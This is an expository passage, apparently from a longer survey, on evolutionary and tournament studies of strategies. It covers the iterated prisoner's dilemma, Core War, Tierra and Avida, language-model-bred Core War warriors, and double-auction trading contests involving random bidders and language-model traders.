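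An unconditional cooperator does much better against an error-prone Tit for Tat player than another Tit for Tat player does, because it never prolongs a feud. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) compares the deterministic memory-one strategies, whose next move depends only on what both players did in the last round. When errors are rare, the best reply to Tit for Tat is Always Cooperate, and the best reply to Always Cooperate is Always Defect. A run-time optimizer with an accurate model of its Tit for Tat opponents would therefore stop retaliating. If every player stopped retaliating, nothing would deter a defector.

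### How much to forgive

The obvious fix is to forgive some defections. A player using this strategy always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability *q* after the opponent defects. A higher *q* ends cycles of retaliation sooner but gives opponents more incentive to defect on purpose.

Write *T* for the payoff to a lone defector (5), *R* for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *S* for a lone cooperator (0). An opponent who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains *T* − *R* = 2 points at first. In the next round the forgiving player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, which costs the opponent *R* − *S* = 3 points. The defection doesn't pay as long as 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most one third. An opponent who defects permanently averages 1 + 4*q* points a round, which is no better than 3 as long as *q* is at most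 one half. The highest safe level of forgiveness is the smaller of the two limits:

$$q = \min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\; \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\} = \min\left\{\tfrac13,\ \tfrac12\right\} = \tfrac13$$

This strategy is called generous Tit for Tat. According to Discover, the Swedish scientist Per Molander had arrived at the one-third rate of forgiveness in the early 1980s. The forgiveness has to be random, because an opponent who knew which defections would go unpunished could defect at those moments. With errors on 1 per cent of moves, two generous players average about 2.97 points a round.

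In a simulation published in 1992, Nowak and Sigmund tested whether selection would produce such a strategy. They drew 100 strategies at random, which differed in how likely they were to cooperate after the opponent cooperated and after it defected, and let the successful ones multiply. At first, generous strategies won. Then they found that Nowak's home-made random number generator had been producing some strategies, including Tit for Tat, too often. With a proper generator, Always Defect won every time.

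Including Tit for Tat in the starting population, even at 1 per cent, reversed the outcome again. Always Defect dominated for about 100 generations, and Tit for Tat barely survived. Once the defectors had eliminated the players they could exploit, Tit for Tat began to spread and the defectors died out. Generous Tit for Tat then displaced Tit for Tat and was firmly established by about generation 300. No cooperative strategy could have won without Tit for Tat, and the researchers had to add it themselves, so the simulation is weaker evidence that cooperation will evolve unaided.

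### Win-stay, lose-shift

Generous Tit for Tat considers only the opponent's last move. The next strategy to beat Tit for Tat also considers its own. Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and changes it if the move earned 0 or 1. In practice it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. Two such players recover from an error like this:

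| Round | First player | Second player | Points | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Both repeat their move |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 | The first repeats, the second changes |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Both change |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Cooperation continues |

Two win-stay, lose-shift players lose 5 points in total after an error, compared with an average of 3 for two generous Tit for Tat players. The advantage of win-stay, lose-shift is that it exploits unconditional cooperators. After accidentally defecting against one, it earns 5 points and so keeps defecting until another error occurs. When errors are rare, it spends half its time exploiting the cooperator and averages 4 points a round to the cooperator's 1.5.

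In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund reported that win-stay, lose-shift was unexpectedly successful in long simulations with mutation and selection. They attributed this to its ability to correct errors and exploit unconditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators can spread in a Tit for Tat population and make it vulnerable to defectors, but they cannot spread among win-stay, lose-shift players.

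*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that win-stay, lose-shift does poorly against unconditional defectors. It alternates between cooperating for 0 points and defecting for 1, averaging half a point a round. The defector averages 3, the same as each of two win-stay, lose-shift players would earn together without errors. With errors on 1 per cent of moves, the defector gets about 2.98 and the pair 2.95 each, so Always Defect can invade under Axelrod's payoffs. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, modelled competition among Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat and win-stay, lose-shift in a finite population with errors and mutation. Selection favoured Always Defect when the benefit of cooperation was below a critical value, and win-stay, lose-shift when it was above. Selection never favoured Tit for Tat,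 though Tit for Tat's presence lowered the critical value.

Win-stay, lose-shift also relies on simultaneous moves, because it no longer corrects errors when players take turns. In a payoff table in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players using it score 106.5 each, slightly more than two Tit for Tat players (104.5) and far less than two unconditional cooperators (190).

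### Lindgren's growing memories

Nowak and Sigmund fixed how much a strategy could remember, but Kristian Lindgren let this evolve in a 1991 simulation. The economist W. Brian Arthur describes the simulation in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*. Every strategy plays every other in a population of fixed size, and successful strategies replicate while unsuccessful ones die. Players make occasional mistakes, and some mutations let a strategy remember more past moves.

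Lindgren stored each strategy as a table with one entry for every history it could distinguish, so each extra remembered move doubled the table's size. The mutation that lengthened memory duplicated the existing table, so the new strategy played exactly like its parent. Longer memory carried no penalty, and a later mutation could change the strategy's response to one of the newly distinguished histories.

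Lindgren's populations went through long periods of little change, interrupted by abrupt collapses in which established strategies died out and new ones, often with longer memories, replaced them. These collapses take time to appear. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that Lindgren's strategies reached a memory of five moves and that his simulations ran for as many as 90,000 generations. They contrast this with a study by David Fogel that evolved finite-state machines, mostly for 200 generations. Cooperation emerged in Fogel's runs, but they were too short to show whether it would also collapse.

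One reason extra memory can help may be that it allows a longer punishment for defection. Win-stay, lose-shift follows a defection with one round of mutual defection, so the defector gets 5 + 1 = 6 points over two rounds, the same as from cooperating. A strategy that remembers two full rounds can require two rounds of mutual defection before it cooperates again. The defector then gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three rounds, compared with 9 from cooperating, so permanent defection averages 2.33 points a round instead of 3. Two copies of the strategy still recover from an accident. Lindgren (1996) reports that a later model using finite-state machines also evolved a very robust error-correcting strategy.

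Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, found persistent and sometimes chaotic swings in cooperation even among strategies that remembered only the previous round, so the instability does not require longer memory.

### Why no strategy stays secure

Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in a 1987 paper in *Nature* that no deterministic strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game if future rounds matter enough. For example, in a population of error-free Tit for Tat players, Tit for Two Tats earns the same score because nobody defects. If mutation occasionally produces a "suspicious" Tit for Tat, which defects on the first move and then copies its opponent, the scores differ. Tit for Tat falls into alternating defections with this mutant and averages 2.5 points a round, while Tit for Two Tats ignores the opening defection and averages close to 3.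 As long as a few of these mutants keep appearing, Tit for Two Tats outscores Tit for Tat and spreads.

García and van Veelen extend the result to every Nash equilibrium, meaning every strategy that no player could improve on by switching while everyone else keeps using it. Each can be displaced through what they call an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant first spreads by chance and then allows in a strategy that could not have invaded alone. For example, Always Cooperate can drift into a Tit for Tat population, and Always Defect can then exploit Always Cooperate.

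Defection, like cooperation, is not permanent. Always Defect was evolutionarily stable in the three-strategy example at the start, but that depended on which strategies were available. In a population of defectors, the suspicious Tit for Tat plays exactly as Always Defect does, so it can spread by chance. Once it is common enough, ordinary Tit for Tat can invade, because it earns 2.5 points a round with the suspicious version, while defectors earn only 1 from each other.

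Both proofs use neutral mutants, which differ from the established strategy only in situations that never come up. Errors undermine Tit for Tat, but they also make those situations come up, and Boyd showed in 1989 that a strategy can then be evolutionarily stable. For example, in a population playing win-stay, lose-shift, an unconditional cooperator does as well as the others if no one makes errors. With errors, the others exploit the cooperator and it dies out.

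### Charging for complexity

Economists gave the players in their models a reason to prefer simple strategies. In a 1986 paper, Ariel Rubinstein had players choose finite-state machines, or automata, and measured a machine's complexity by its number of states. If two machines earned the same payoff, a player preferred the one with fewer states.

Even a preference this weak makes Tit for Tat unstable. Its machine has two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. When two copies meet without errors, neither ever enters the defecting state, so a player can drop that state without losing points. The simpler machine is Always Cooperate, which a defector can exploit. Without a preference for simpler machines, Always Cooperate can spread in a Tit for Tat population only by chance, but with one, selection favours it.

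In 1992, Binmore and Samuelson's *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* adapted evolutionary stability to this setting and identified a machine that survives, which they named Tat for Tit. It plays win-stay, lose-shift but starts by defecting, then changes its move whenever the opponent defects. Two copies defect once and cooperate from then on, so they use both states and can't drop either without loss. Against an unconditional cooperator, the machine defects forever. Under Axelrod's payoffs, Always Defect would tie with it at 3 points a round and win because it is simpler, so Tat for Tit survives only if mutual cooperation scores slightly more.

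Their more general result is that only outcomes with the highest combined payoff are evolutionarily viable. But this depends on using complexity only to break ties. *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity* (1996) changes only that assumption, giving each unit of complexity a definite cost. A folk theorem then replaces the unique prediction, so a wide range of outcomes, cooperative and uncooperative, can persist.

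Limits on complexity can also help cooperation directly. García and van Veelen point out that a machine with too few states cannot count to the last round of a match of known length, so it can't reason backward from that round, which is what leads calculating players to defect from the start.

### When complexity is free

Axelrod's tournaments, and the evolutionary simulations that he and Lindgren ran, did not penalise a strategy for its length. A long rule that behaves exactly like Tit for Tat earns the same score, so selection does not favour the short version. Mutation, if anything, favours long rules, because there are far more of them. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* counts 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 deterministic strategies with a memory of one round and 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 with a memory of two.

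Whether the extra length is useful depends on the opponents. In most of Axelrod's 40 runs, strings with 64 instructions for play evolved behaviour close to a rule that needs only two. In the 11 exceptional runs, the additional instructions raised scores because one of the eight opponents was exploitable and the strings could evolve to identify it. When players make errors, a strategy that remembers its own last move can recover from mistakes while still exploiting unconditional cooperators, and one that remembers a second round can punish for longer. A strategy that already has these advantages gains nothing from remembering more.

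A penalty for complexity would heavily disadvantage run-time optimizers. For example, the number of states needed to store DOWNING's two running estimates exactly grows with the length of the match. But none of these simulations tested such a program, with or without a penalty, because their strategies could only look up the next move or draw it at random. García and van Veelen's argument covers more sophisticated players, because it places no limit on how a strategy chooses its moves. They conclude that greater cognitive ability would do little to stop the cycles between cooperation and defection, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how mutation explores new strategies.

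## Programs that fight and copy themselves in computer memory, 1984 to 2026

In the prisoner's dilemma simulations, a program could only cooperate or defect, and the simulator did all the copying. Programs in Core War, a game that A. K. Dewdney described in *Scientific American* in 1984, can copy themselves and destroy each other's instructions. Two later systems, Tierra and Avida, added mutation so that self-copying programs could evolve. In 2026, researchers used a language model to evolve new Core War programs.

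### Core War

A Core War program, or warrior, is a short list of instructions in Redcode, a simplified machine language. A simulator loads two or more warriors at random places in one circular memory, which usually has 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. The warriors then take turns executing one instruction at a time. The memory does not separate code from data, so a warrior can read, execute or overwrite any cell, including its opponent's next instruction. A warrior crashes if it executes a DAT instruction, which only stores data, and the last warrior running wins.

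*Corewar* (Harris, 2009) explains three early warriors. Imp is a single instruction that copies itself into the next cell. On its next turn it executes the copy, so it moves through memory one cell at a time and overwrites whatever is in the way. An opponent that Imp overwrites begins executing Imp's instruction and keeps running as another Imp, so Imp can tie but cannot win unless the opponent crashes by accident. Dwarf occupies four cells and writes a DAT instruction into every fourth cell of memory, so it does not overwrite its own working code when it has gone all the way around memory. Mice copies itself to another part of memory and starts the copy running, and then both go on copying. It won the first Core War tournament, in 1986.

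Players now recognize three main types, named after the throws in rock-paper-scissors. Replicators such as Mice usually beat bombers such as Dwarf, because a bomber has to hit every copy. Scanners, which look for occupied cells before they attack, usually beat replicators. A scanner can plant an instruction that makes one copy start useless processes endlessly. All of a warrior's processes share its turns, so a single hit slows every copy down. But search code makes scanners long, and bombers, which don't search, tend to hit them first.

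No type of warrior is best against every set of opponents. Automated online contests called hills keep a ranked list of warriors, match each new entry against all of them and drop the lowest. When replicators fill a hill, scanners do well there, and their success makes room for bombers, which in turn make room for replicators.

A longer program is easier to find and hit in Core War, a disadvantage that length did not have in Axelrod's tournaments. But a long program can follow a more complicated plan, and sometimes it runs faster because it spends less time looping. All the types of program that Harris describes are heuristics. Even a scanner, which gathers information during the battle, has a fixed response to what it finds and doesn't compare the likely results of different attacks.

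### Tierra: no score except copying

Thomas Ray, a biologist then at the University of Delaware, learned about self-copying code through Core War, according to *TIERRA*, Stanford's online summary of his work. He wanted programs that could evolve, and he thought Core War programs probably could not, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, counts about 10<sup>11</sup> possible Redcode instructions once the numbers inside them are included, whereas the language he designed for Tierra has 32. Tierra programs also locate code in memory by matching short patterns instead of using numerical addresses. For example, a jump followed by the pattern 0001 goes to the nearest 1110.

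Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions. Only the program that owns a block of memory can write to it, so Core War's bombing is impossible, but programs can read and execute their neighbours' code. The simulator gives the programs processor time in turn and occasionally flips a bit. Once memory is about 80 per cent full, it starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that make errors are deleted sooner. In *Tierra*, a later account, Ray describes the ability to replicate as the only clearly defined fitness criterion he imposed.

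He started each population with one hand-written program of 80 instructions. This ancestor finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory that size. It then copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time, and starts the copy running. Each copy after the first takes 813 steps.

One flipped bit was enough to produce a parasite. If it changes the pattern that marks the ancestor's copying procedure into the pattern that marks the end of the program, the program measures its own length as 45 instructions and produces offspring without the copying procedure. When the offspring searches for that procedure, it may find a neighbour's and run it. These parasites reproduced faster than the ancestor because they had less to copy. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach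 and died, and the hosts recovered.

Further types evolved in response, with these lengths:

| Type | Instructions | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself with its own code |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Parasites of length 45 die out around it |
| Second parasite | 51 | Can persist alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Takes over the processor of any parasite that runs its code |
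| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Can reproduce only next to a similar program |
| Cheater | 27 | Intercepts control as it passes between social programs |

Of the fifteen parasites of length 51 that Ray tested against the resistant host, only one could persist. The hyper-parasite eliminated parasites altogether. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying code, the code loaded the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which copied the hyper-parasite from then on. With the parasites gone, most neighbours were close relatives. Shorter programs then spread that relied on a neighbour to pass control back to them, and the cheaters exploited this arrangement.

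Parasites also helped a wider range of hosts survive. Ray placed hosts of 20 different lengths together with mutation turned off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 15 lengths remained after 35 million instructions.

Tierra could produce very economical programs. The University of Delaware's *Messenger* reports that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. But programs became short largely because of how Ray divided up processor time. He gave a program of length *n* a time slice proportional to $n^p$ and chose *p* himself. If copying takes time roughly in proportion to length, the number of turns a program needs to make a copy is proportional to

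$$\frac{n}{n^p} = n^{1-p}$$

With *p* = 0, a program half as long reproduces about twice as fast. With *p* = 1, length by itself makes no difference, and with *p* above 1, long programs have the advantage. In Ray's longest runs, where *p* was 1, programs with 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions of running time. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within another million or two instructions of running time. In one run that favoured large programs, some grew past 23,000 instructions. Ray did not score the programs, but his choice of *p* had much the same effect as rewarding or penalizing length.

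Faster programs are not always shorter either. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that evolution made programs up to 5.75 times as efficient within a few hours, and that it produced a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. Unrolling makes the code longer by writing out the repeated part of a loop several times, so that the program spends less time checking whether to go round again.

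The ancestor computes its own length, so it represents itself. In one run, evolution produced programs that measured only the distance from their beginning to their middle and doubled it. But none of the programs Ray describes estimates how many descendants a course of action would leave, although selection acted on that number. Even the hyper-parasite's takeover, which looks planned, is a fixed sequence of instructions that happens to work when a parasite runs it.

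### Avida: rewards for set tasks

In Avida, each program has its own memory, and the experimenter can reward it for doing particular calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), used Avida to study how complicated abilities arise. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but do nothing else. Each offspring went into its parent's cell or a neighbouring one and replaced any program already there.

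A program received processor time in proportion to its length, which removed the automatic advantage of being short. It received more if it performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The easiest functions each doubled its processor time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. To perform EQU, a program had to take in two strings and output a 1 at every position where they matched and a 0 at every position where they differed. The rewards multiplied, so a program that performed all nine functions got about 33.5 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

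EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When Lenski and colleagues stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, it still evolved in 124 of 360. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, although these populations tried more variants (an average of 21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). The simpler functions provided parts that later mutations could combine, but only if selection preserved them. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they biased the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They answer that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the result still depended on a reward table that people had designed.

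Programs sometimes lost fitness on the way to evolving EQU. In one population that the researchers traced mutation by mutation, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the program's fitness. Only two individuals ever carried that version. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful one, EQU disappeared. Selection acted on current fitness, not future benefits, so it was luck that the harmful mutation survived until the next one occurred.

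The first programs to perform EQU had between 49 and 356 instructions, and most populations had evolved longer programs before then. In the traced population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, 35 of which were necessary for the task. Selection for a difficult task, with no penalty for length, favoured complicated programs over simple ones.

These programs perform computations but don't use them to decide what to do. The reward table is part of the simulator, and a program that performs EQU has no record of the reward for it, so it would keep performing EQU even if the experimenters removed the reward.

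### Digital Red Queen

Harris wrote in 2009 that programs bred by genetic algorithms occasionally won Core War tournaments, but most such methods worked only in small memories. In January 2026, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues reported in *Digital Red Queen* that they had used a language model to breed warriors for the full 8,000-cell game. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for the idea that a species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

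The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, replaces random mutation. It receives a short Redcode manual, an existing warrior, and an instruction to change the warrior in ways that could improve it. The simulator then tests the result. To avoid settling too early on one kind of program, the search sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. A new warrior competes only with the warrior already in its square. Without the grid, the search produced worse warriors.

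The score combines survival with eliminating others. In a battle of *N* warriors lasting *T* steps, warrior *i* earns

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A_\tau^i}{\sum_j A_\tau^j}$$

where $A_\tau^i$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it isn't. At each step, in other words, the survivors divide a fixed reward equally. If two warriors both last the whole battle, each earns 1. If one crashes the other halfway through, they earn 1.5 and 0.5. With three or more in a battle, a warrior gains just as much when somebody else makes the kill.

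The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Without evolution, a warrior from the language model beat only 1.7 per cent of the human-written warriors on average. After evolution, 283 of the 294 (96.3 per cent) lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, and 89.1 per cent lost to at least one. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent. A player would need to know the opponent in advance to pick the right specialist, so the 96.3 per cent figure doesn't describe how well any single program would do in a tournament. In 1987, some strategies evolved by Axelrod's genetic algorithm had similarly done well by exploiting one of eight fixed opponents.

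In the second experiment, the opponents changed from round to round. Each of 96 runs began with a different human-written warrior. The first round produced a warrior to beat it, and each later round produced another to beat the winners of earlier rounds, which stayed unchanged. (Developers of game-playing systems for StarCraft II also trained them against past versions.) The researchers varied how many previous winners a new warrior had to face, then tested the resulting warriors against 317 human-written programs.

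Over successive rounds, the warriors on average beat or tied with a growing share of the human-written programs. This happened at every history length, even when each new warrior faced only the last winner. A longer history had a clearer effect on cycles, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Increasing the history from one previous winner to ten reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent. A warrior bred only to beat the latest winner may lose to an older one, and a longer history selects against that weakness.

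The best warriors became strong generalists. One that the researchers print in full beat 80.13 per cent of the human-written programs and beat or tied with 84.54 per cent. Another combines replication with bombing. Across the runs, warriors that started many processes tended to score highest, probably because an opponent has to stop them all. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over more memory did better. Kumar and colleagues treat these patterns as a rough guide because the averages combine scores earned against different opponents.

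Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, though not in code. The researchers defined behaviour as a warrior's list of scores against the human-written programs. Differences between these lists shrank over the rounds, even though the runs had started from different warriors. The convergence was weak, visible only in the average over many runs, and the fitted curve implies that it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. Because the lists record results and not tactics, two warriors that win in different ways can still count as similar.

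The researchers compared code by using a language-processing model to convert each program's text into a list of numbers. By this measure, the programs from different runs remained as varied as before. The measure is imperfect, since two programs can do the same thing with differently written code. But the finding fits the results from Avida, where different populations reached EQU with different programs.

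A simple statistical model using the same numerical descriptions of code accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in how many human-written programs a warrior could beat or tie with, so success can be partly forecast without running the battles. The evolved warriors did no forecasting themselves. They are trained rules, although a warrior's code can change during a battle.

The language model was the only part of the system that might have anticipated the consequences of a change, since it may have drawn on its knowledge of programming when it proposed one. But it received no information about how its earlier changes had performed, and it took no part in the battles. Larger models brought no significant improvement in preliminary tests. The researchers report no comparison with random changes, so it is unknown how much the model's knowledge contributed beyond producing programs that ran.

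## Trading and social-learning tournaments, 1990 to 2010

Few of the programs described so far made forecasts while they played. Two tournaments held between 1990 and 2010 attracted many that did. A rule of thumb won the first, a simulated market at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. The second tested when agents should copy one another, and its winner estimated the future payoffs of its options during play.

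### The Santa Fe double auction

In a double auction, buyers raise their bids and sellers lower their offers until someone accepts. Many stock and commodity exchanges work this way, but the game was too complex for game theorists to solve, so the organizers of the Santa Fe Institute's tournament decided to see how programs would play it. Their guide for entrants, *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), cites Axelrod's tournaments as part of the inspiration and offers $10,000 in prize money, shared in proportion to trading profits.

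Each program buys or sells tokens. On each token traded, a buyer earns its private value for that token minus the price, and a seller earns the price minus its private cost. Trading alternates between bid-offer steps and buy-sell steps. In a bid-offer step, buyers may bid above the current bid and sellers may offer below the current offer, and the best of each becomes current. In a buy-sell step, the holder of the current bid may accept the current offer, and the holder of the current offer may accept the current bid. Nobody else may trade while both are standing. A trade clears the current bid and offer.

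The guide works through an example with three buyers and three sellers:

| Step | Current bid | Current offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 410 | No trade |
| 2 | 130 | 330 | No trade |
| 3 | 175 | 250 | Seller accepts 175 |
| 4 | 80 | 250 | No trade |
| 5 | 125 | 225 | No trade |
| 6 | 180 | 200 | Buyer accepts 200 |

The seller at step 3 had a cost of 100 and earned 75. She would have earned twice as much if the buyer had accepted her offer of 250, but a seller who holds out for that price risks losing the lead to a rival in the next step. The guide also suggests that a trader could "hang behind" until a trade seems close and then jump in, though it warns that this takes good knowledge of how the others will behave.

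Thirty programs competed in 1990 and 1991. The winner, by Todd Kaplan, left the bargaining to others until the bid and offer were close together or time was running out, then took the deal. *KaplanStrategy*, a version written for the open-source auction simulator JASA, describes the final move as an attempt to "steal the bid". The phrase fits the Santa Fe rules, under which a waiting buyer has to become the current bidder before it can accept an offer. If nobody had traded at step 6, such a buyer could have bid 199 at the next step, probably become the current bidder, and paid 200 or less, after the other traders had brought the offer down from 250.

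Rust, Miller and Palmer report in *Characterizing Effective Trading Strategies* that a simple rule of thumb significantly outperformed more complex programs in a wide range of market conditions. The losing programs included some that predicted prices statistically, some that optimized explicitly and some that learned. A single mistake like DOWNING's starting values can't explain why such different kinds of sophisticated program lost. The result doesn't rule out that a better optimizer could win, and entrants in the later Trading Agent Competition did win by calculation.

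Kaplan's program also needed other traders to make the bids and offers that it waited for, which limits how far selection could spread it. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that traders meet in pairs to divide a gain of 100. Two bargainers get 50 each. A trader who waits gets 60 from a bargainer, who is left with 40. Two waiting traders leave things so late that half of their deals fall through, and they average 25 each. If a share *k* of the population waits, the average profits are

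$$\text{wait: } 60-35k \qquad \text{bargain: } 50-10k$$

Traders who wait earn more than the others as long as fewer than 40 per cent of traders wait. In an ecological simulation the shares would settle at that point, with everyone earning 46, compared with 50 if nobody waited. In a real double auction the break-even point would depend on the rules and on the other strategies present, but a market made up entirely of Kaplan's program has the same problem, because every trader is waiting for somebody else to name a serious price.

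### Random bidders

Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) report that prices in the Santa Fe market typically converged to the competitive equilibrium, where buyers want as many tokens as sellers will supply. Efficiency, the total profit of all traders as a share of the largest possible total, was nearly 100 per cent.

Gode and Sunder (1993) ran markets in which "zero-intelligence" programs submitted random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no buyer could pay more than its value and no seller could accept less than its cost. This restriction was enough to bring the markets' efficiency close to 100 per cent.

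In a small example, three buyers value a token at 100, 80 and 40, and three sellers have costs of 20, 50 and 90. The maximum total profit is 110, reached when the buyers at 100 and 80 trade with the sellers at 20 and 50 and the other two stay out. Buyers and sellers are repeatedly paired at random. The buyer bids a random amount up to its value, the seller asks a random amount between its cost and 200, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. By the time no profitable trade remains, the traders have earned, on average, 95 per cent of the maximum profit.

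The restriction largely determines who trades. The seller with a cost of 90 can trade only with the buyer at 100, and their random prices are compatible in about 0.5 per cent of their meetings, compared with 18 per cent for the same buyer and the seller with a cost of 20. Without the restriction, all six would eventually trade, for a total profit of 60 and an efficiency of 55 per cent.

Efficiency is therefore poor evidence that the traders in a market are rational, and a poor measure of how well any one trader is doing. A buyer that pays 99 for a token it values at 100 does not reduce efficiency, since the seller gains whatever the buyer gives up, but it would finish near the bottom of a tournament.

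Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the market and not from the traders' motivation or intelligence. *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (1997) again attributed it to market rules, provided that individuals stay within them. The weak point is the ban on losses. An exchange can stop people from spending money they don't have, but it can't stop a buyer from paying more than a token is worth to them, because it has no access to that value. Real traders have to refuse bad deals themselves, which takes very little intelligence but some regard for profit.

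The computer scientist Dave Cliff objected on different grounds, arguing that random bidders trade near the competitive price only if supply and demand have suitable shapes. If five buyers each value a token at 100 and ten sellers each have a cost of 50, competition should push the price down to 50, because there are twice as many sellers as buyers. Under the random procedure above, with the price set halfway between bid and offer, the average price stays at 75. The traders realize every possible gain, so efficiency is 100 per cent, but the sellers keep half of the profit that competition would have given entirely to the buyers. To bring the price down, sellers have to notice that they are failing to sell and lower their offers, which random bidders never do.

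Efficiency also depends on the shape of supply and demand. In the example with six traders, the 5 per cent loss arises entirely because the buyer at 40 and the seller at 90 sometimes take the place of someone with more to gain. Without those two, random bidding is fully efficient. In *Explorations in Evolutionary Market-Mechanism Design*, Cliff later asked why markets for robot traders should keep auction rules that people designed for people.

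### Trader contests since 2020

Simple trading programs have continued to beat more sophisticated ones in some conditions. In 2020, *Fools Rush In* compared trading programs in simulations that took their reaction speed into account. AA, which many researchers had considered the best program available, adapts to both short-term and long-term changes in the market. It lost to SHVR, which just improves on the best current price by the smallest amount allowed. Earlier studies had found that AA's success depended on which other programs were in the market.

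More recent contests use language models as traders. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) set up some markets with a single model and others, called "battle royale" competitions, with several. Prices typically stayed close to the asset's fundamental value, without the booms and crashes that people produce in such experiments. The models also held more similar portfolios than people do. Most of them forecast prices better than human traders, but their ability to forecast rationally varied widely.

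After Gode and Sunder, prices near fundamental value are more informative than high efficiency, because random bidders can trade efficiently at the wrong price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) applies this stricter test to language models in a double auction, examining whether they converge to the competitive equilibrium as people do.

*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulates households buying and selling electricity in repeated double auctions. It compares language models with random bidders, which serve as a benchmark, and with a simple learning program that mostly uses whichever price has worked best so far and occasionally tries another. Early on, the language models completed more trades and produced more total profit, because the learning program needed the equivalent of about 40 days to find good prices. But sellers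 took a growing and disproportionate share of the profit. As in the example with ten sellers, a market can produce a high total profit and still divide it very differently from what the theory of competition predicts.

### Whether accurate traders end up with the money

The market selection hypothesis is another argument for expecting rational markets. It holds that even if many traders have false beliefs, they should lose money to those with accurate ones, until only the accurate traders have enough wealth to affect prices. This process resembles an ecological simulation in which wealth takes the place of offspring.

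Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, work out when it holds. They begin with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. In these markets, long-run survival depends only on the accuracy of traders' beliefs and on their discount factors, which measure how much they value consumption in the next period relative to consumption now. A trader with a higher discount factor saves more.

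The calculation is simplest for two traders, A and B, whose utility is the logarithm of consumption. After each event, the ratio of A's consumption to B's changes to

$$\frac{c_A'}{c_B'} = \frac{c_A}{c_B}\cdot\frac{\beta_A\,p_A}{\beta_B\,p_B}$$

where $\beta$ is a trader's discount factor and *p* is the probability that the trader had given to the event that occurred. Suppose that they bet on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A knows this, and B thinks the coin is fair. If they are equally patient, the ratio rises by a fifth after heads and falls by a fifth after tails. Heads come up often enough for it to grow by about 2 per cent a toss on average. After 100 tosses, A typically consumes about seven and a half times as much as B, and B's share eventually dwindles to nothing.

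A difference in saving can reverse this. If A's discount factor is 0.96 and B's is 0.99, the ratio shrinks by about 1 per cent a toss on average. A then disappears because A spends too much, even though A's beliefs are perfectly accurate.

Blume and Easley find that, all else being equal, the market favours traders who learn by Bayes' rule and have not ruled out the truth in advance. Among these, it favours those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate, because each extra unknown makes a trader's forecasts slightly worse while the trader learns. A trader's consumption relative to that of a rival with one fewer unknown shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, or by a factor on the order of a hundred after 10,000 periods. Simpler models have this advantage only if they include the truth. B's model of the coin has nothing to estimate but excludes the truth, and B loses to the learner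 much faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$.

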